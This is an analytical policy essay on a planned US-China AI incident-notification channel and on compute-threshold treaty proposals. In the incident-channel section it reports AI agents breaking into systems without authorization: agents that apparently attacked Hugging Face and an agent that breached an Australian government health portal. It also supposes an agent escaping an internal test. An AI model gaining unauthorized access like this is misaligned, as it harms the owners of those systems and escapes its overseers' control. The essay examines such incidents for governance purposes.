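Those differences are minor compared with what both texts leave out. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements in mid-November still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

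Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The Chinese account of the meeting, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control.

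The leaders' meeting was separate from the formal dialogue, which Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng lead. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had set the next session for 27 November. It is unclear whether that session took place, so it is not yet evidence that the dialogue has produced anything.

### What an incident channel needs

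Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told the US government's international broadcaster VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They could then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Domestic reporting has to come first because a government can't warn the other about incidents it doesn't know about.

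The US has no federal duty of this kind. Suppose an agent built by a Californian company breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers without putting anyone in immediate danger. If California's law covered the incident, the company would have 15 days to report it to a state office, and the federal government could alert China only after that office passed the report on. China's 2023 measures cover only services offered to the public, so they would not clearly apply to an agent that escaped from an internal test.

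Even a strict deadline only helps once the developer knows what happened. The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13, but OpenAI did not conclude until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August technical report.

In 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, state senator Jerry McNerney suggested that California would be a natural partner for China because it already has a reporting law. He thought the state could build trust and test a framework while the federal government moved more slowly. California could share its experience with reporting forms, but it could not promise that the United States would send a warning. The US Constitution bars states from making treaties, and most of the incidents that worry both governments involve national security.

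The two sides also need a common definition of an incident. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An OpenAI agent recently breached an Australian government health data portal. If the portal had been Chinese, the breach would have fit Triolo's description, but not necessarily Chan's.

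Whichever definition the US and China choose, each country's domestic reporting has to cover every incident it promises to share. Illinois requires reports mainly for incidents involving death, injury or a risk of catastrophe. If the US promised to tell China about every unauthorized intrusion, American developers could obey Illinois law and still give the federal government nothing to pass on. The federal government would have to lower the reporting threshold by law, rely on developers to volunteer the information, or make a narrower promise to China.

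Yuyuan Tantian lists similar gaps: which incidents the two sides must report, how quickly, what information they must share, and what happens if one side doesn't comply. Setting penalties for noncompliance would go further than anything either government has announced. It would require domestic law if the penalties applied to companies, or something closer to a treaty if they applied to governments.

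Each side also needs someone to answer the call. Bessent and He run the dialogue through the two countries' trade talks, which gives it senior attention but not much technical expertise. Triolo expects each side to need dedicated technical staff, either in an existing AI safety institution or in a new regulatory body. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach the leaders themselves quickly. The responsible office would therefore need to be able to reach both engineers and the president.

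Triolo says whether the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A useful warning could cover only which systems were affected and when, how to block the agent, and the fact that nobody had ordered the attack. It would not have to describe the model or how the company discovered the problem.

A communication channel between governments may be most valuable for assuring the other side that nobody ordered an attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not deliberate. A channel lets a government say so quickly, but one that had attacked deliberately could send the same message. The recipient would still need its own evidence, such as records of the agent's activity, before believing it.

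### What can work without matching licensing laws

These requirements can apply whether or not a developer needs permission to release a model. In the running example, States A and B could promise to warn each other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system from their own territory had broken into a network in the other state. State A would keep its licences, and State B would keep its published reports. Each would need a domestic duty to report intrusions and a few people to handle the messages, a much smaller change than creating a licensing agency.

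Exchanging test methods is similar. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the two sides to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Chinese officials could use these practices when reviewing a new service, and American developers could adopt them voluntarily.

Starting rules would matter more if the talks moved on to compulsory duties. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Chinese officials could add a safety requirement to their existing reviews, while the US Congress would have to pass a law.

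Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong also distinguished reporting requirements from limits on development. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish news report, says they opposed American executives' calls to slow AI down. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, wanted restrictions to target systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals, not AI development in general. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, proposed safety standards and mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation. These were personal views, not official policy, but they suggest that a reporting requirement would meet less resistance in China than a limit on training.

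### Strict and regulated thresholds

Most treaty proposals start with limits on training. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight of them and found that four specify compute thresholds. They distinguish a strict threshold, above which a treaty would prohibit an activity, from a regulated threshold, above which the activity would need a licence or official monitoring.

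The four proposals are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *Keep the Future Human*, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025). The table gives their thresholds as Koopmanschap and Barten record them. An H100 is an Nvidia AI processor that can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second.

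| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training regulated above | Limits on computing clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement* | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| *Toward a Global Regime* | 10^25 FLOP | None listed | None listed |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | Licence above 10^17 FLOP per second, prohibition above 10^19 |
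| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | Licence above 10^18 FLOP per second, prohibition above 10^20 |

The review gives the same figure for training as *Toward a Global Regime* but omits that proposal's typical figure for clusters, 10^20 operations per second.

The strict limits on training differ by a factor of 1,000. A new model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP would be illegal under the first two proposals and would need a licence under the other two. Even GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 20 times the training compute that *An International Agreement* allows for new models, if Belfield's estimate is right.

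This difference reflects a disagreement over how capable a model people can safely build, so negotiators could not settle it by agreeing on a unit or a counting method. A compromise limit might satisfy no one. A government that considered models above 10^24 FLOP too dangerous would gain little from a limit of 10^26.

Compute limits may also have to fall over time. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a dangerous capability, so a fixed limit gradually covers less of the risk. A treaty would need a way to lower its limit, and each member would need a way to lower its own limit to match, which is harder where a statute sets the number.

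### What each proposal would ask of governments

Belfield's plan for an International AI Agency is the most gradual of the proposals compared here. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, the agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the technology's benefits. Belfield expects member countries' laws to develop in steps. Developers would first have to tell their government about large training runs, and later submit a risk assessment and perhaps wait for approval. Governments would also tighten security requirements, audit data centres and eventually decide whether developers could release high-risk models.

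The agency would grow in a similar way, from joint tests by government AI institutes to trial inspections of data centres. Belfield notes that the IAEA's first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. A country could therefore join before it had a full licensing system, although the plan sets no deadline for having one.

The US federal government and the UK, which have no binding safety rules for frontier developers, would have to change the most. The EU would mainly need the power to approve training runs, and China would have to extend its reviews to cover training and catastrophic risks.

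Belfield proposes two kinds of compensation. The agency would help members with skills and computing infrastructure, and a separate Secure Chips Agreement would let states import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their AI regulation. For a country that has no chip industry and wants to build data centres, access to chips could easily be worth more than a new regulator would cost.

The offer is weaker for the two countries that matter most. The United States controls the export of many of the most advanced chips, so other members would find it hard to withhold them from it. China is trying to replace American chips with its own. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they could buy under licence, though he also thought China was "probably many years behind". The US restricts China's access partly because the two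 countries compete economically and militarily. China could therefore adopt every rule the agency recommended and still not get the chips, unless Washington promised to relax its restrictions in return.

*An International Agreement* would require more abrupt changes. Members would have to monitor training above 10^22 FLOP and ban it above 10^24. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the proposal also includes official approval before training, inspectors in data centres and a rule that chips be consolidated into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. The consolidation rule would therefore reach universities and small companies that no current AI law treats as frontier developers.

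The US and China would give up the most under this treaty, because their companies train many of the models it would forbid. A country with no large developers would give up much less, though it would still have to register and inspect its chips.

*A Narrow Path* would let companies keep training models between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP if they had a licence. It would also require cloud providers to check their customers' identities and AI chips to be capable of remote shutdown. The EU could keep its current threshold of 10^25 FLOP but would have to require a licence above it, while the American states and South Korea would have to change both their thresholds and what they require of developers. China would also need a new law, because it requires clearance before a public launch, not before training.

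Koopmanschap and Barten compare the technical measures in these proposals, not how the treaties would be governed, so their review does not show whether either proposal offers poorer members money or extra time.

Differences between existing laws are only a small part of what makes these treaties hard to accept. How hard it would be for a country to adjust depends on how far its own law is from the treaty, and that distance could be very large even if all the parties had identical laws. For example, if the US and China both adopted California's law, both would still have to ban or license training that it allows.

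### Talks among more countries

China and the US also disagree about who should take part. Yuyuan Tantian wants more countries to have a say in governing AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The US has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

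The US hosts the G20 leaders' summit in Miami in December, so the summit is unlikely to create a new duty for developers. The G7's reporting framework is voluntary. A UN agreement could bind the countries that accepted it, but not the United States without its consent. A forum with more members would therefore not, by itself, produce the domestic reporting law that an incident channel needs.

### Is rivalry the main barrier?

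Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that the US and China can agree on much more. According to VOA, he said that China is close enough to the US in AI to believe it can catch up, and that the limited results of the September summit may be near the most the relationship allows. On this view, more similar laws would make little difference, because each government would still refuse any limit that might make it lose the race.

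Recent events give this view some support. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the new American rule on renting restricted chips abroad came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that China threatened countermeasures. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Despite this rivalry, the leaders promised more cooperation on AI that week, though their promises required little of them.

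Distrust and rivalry are different obstacles to an agreement. Two governments could both prefer a limit on training to an unrestricted race and still reject the limit because each expected the other to cheat. Better verification could help in that case, but even perfect verification would not persuade a government that wanted to win the race.

Verification is also difficult for technical reasons. Koopmanschap and Barten divide it into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones, and they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as thresholds drop. In the study they rely on, satellite images revealed every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed the few smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel. Deliberate concealment makes the search harder, and Koopmanschap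 and Barten could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

How easy a treaty would be to break in secret depends heavily on the training compute limit negotiators choose. At full speed, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, but would need more than 30 years to reach 10^27. A hidden cluster of 100,000 could reach 10^27 in less than four months. A 10^24 limit would prevent more of the dangerous training if everyone obeyed it, but it would be much easier to break in secret than a 10^27 limit.

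The table sets out evidence that could help separate these explanations. The expectations are inferences, not findings from the sources.

| Main barrier | What one would expect | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Different rules | Agreement where no new law is needed, and faster progress after domestic laws change | The US and China agreed on a channel and on human control of military AI without changing developers' duties |
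| Rivalry | Refusal of costly limits even where laws match and compliance is easy to check | New chip restrictions, but continued talks |
| Distrust | Acceptance of limits once each side can check the other | A promise on military AI with no public plan for checking it |
| Weak verification | Agreement on large, visible data centres before small ones | No agreed limits on either |

The first row supports the rules explanation less than it seems to, because rivals also prefer promises that require little of them. The military understanding is one such promise. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice or how anyone would monitor compliance.

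The US, the EU, the UK and South Korea are allies, and several of them already test models together, but they still have no common rules for releasing models. Rivalry with China therefore cannot be the only barrier to an agreement. This does not prove that different laws are the cause, because the allies also disagree about how much regulation they want.

A new American reporting law would better test whether the missing law is holding back the channel with China. Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents to the federal government. If the two countries then agreed within a few months on which incidents to report, a deadline and a responsible office, the missing law was probably a large part of the problem. If they still could not agree on which incidents to report, rivalry or distrust would be a better explanation. The test would be imperfect because an accident alarming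 enough to make Congress act might also make both governments more willing to cooperate.

For now, different rules seem to matter more for the incident channel than for limits on training. Both governments say they want the channel to work, but it needs reporting duties that the US federal government lacks. Even if the two countries had started with identical laws, a limit on training would still require each government to give up models it could otherwise build and to trust that the other had done the same.
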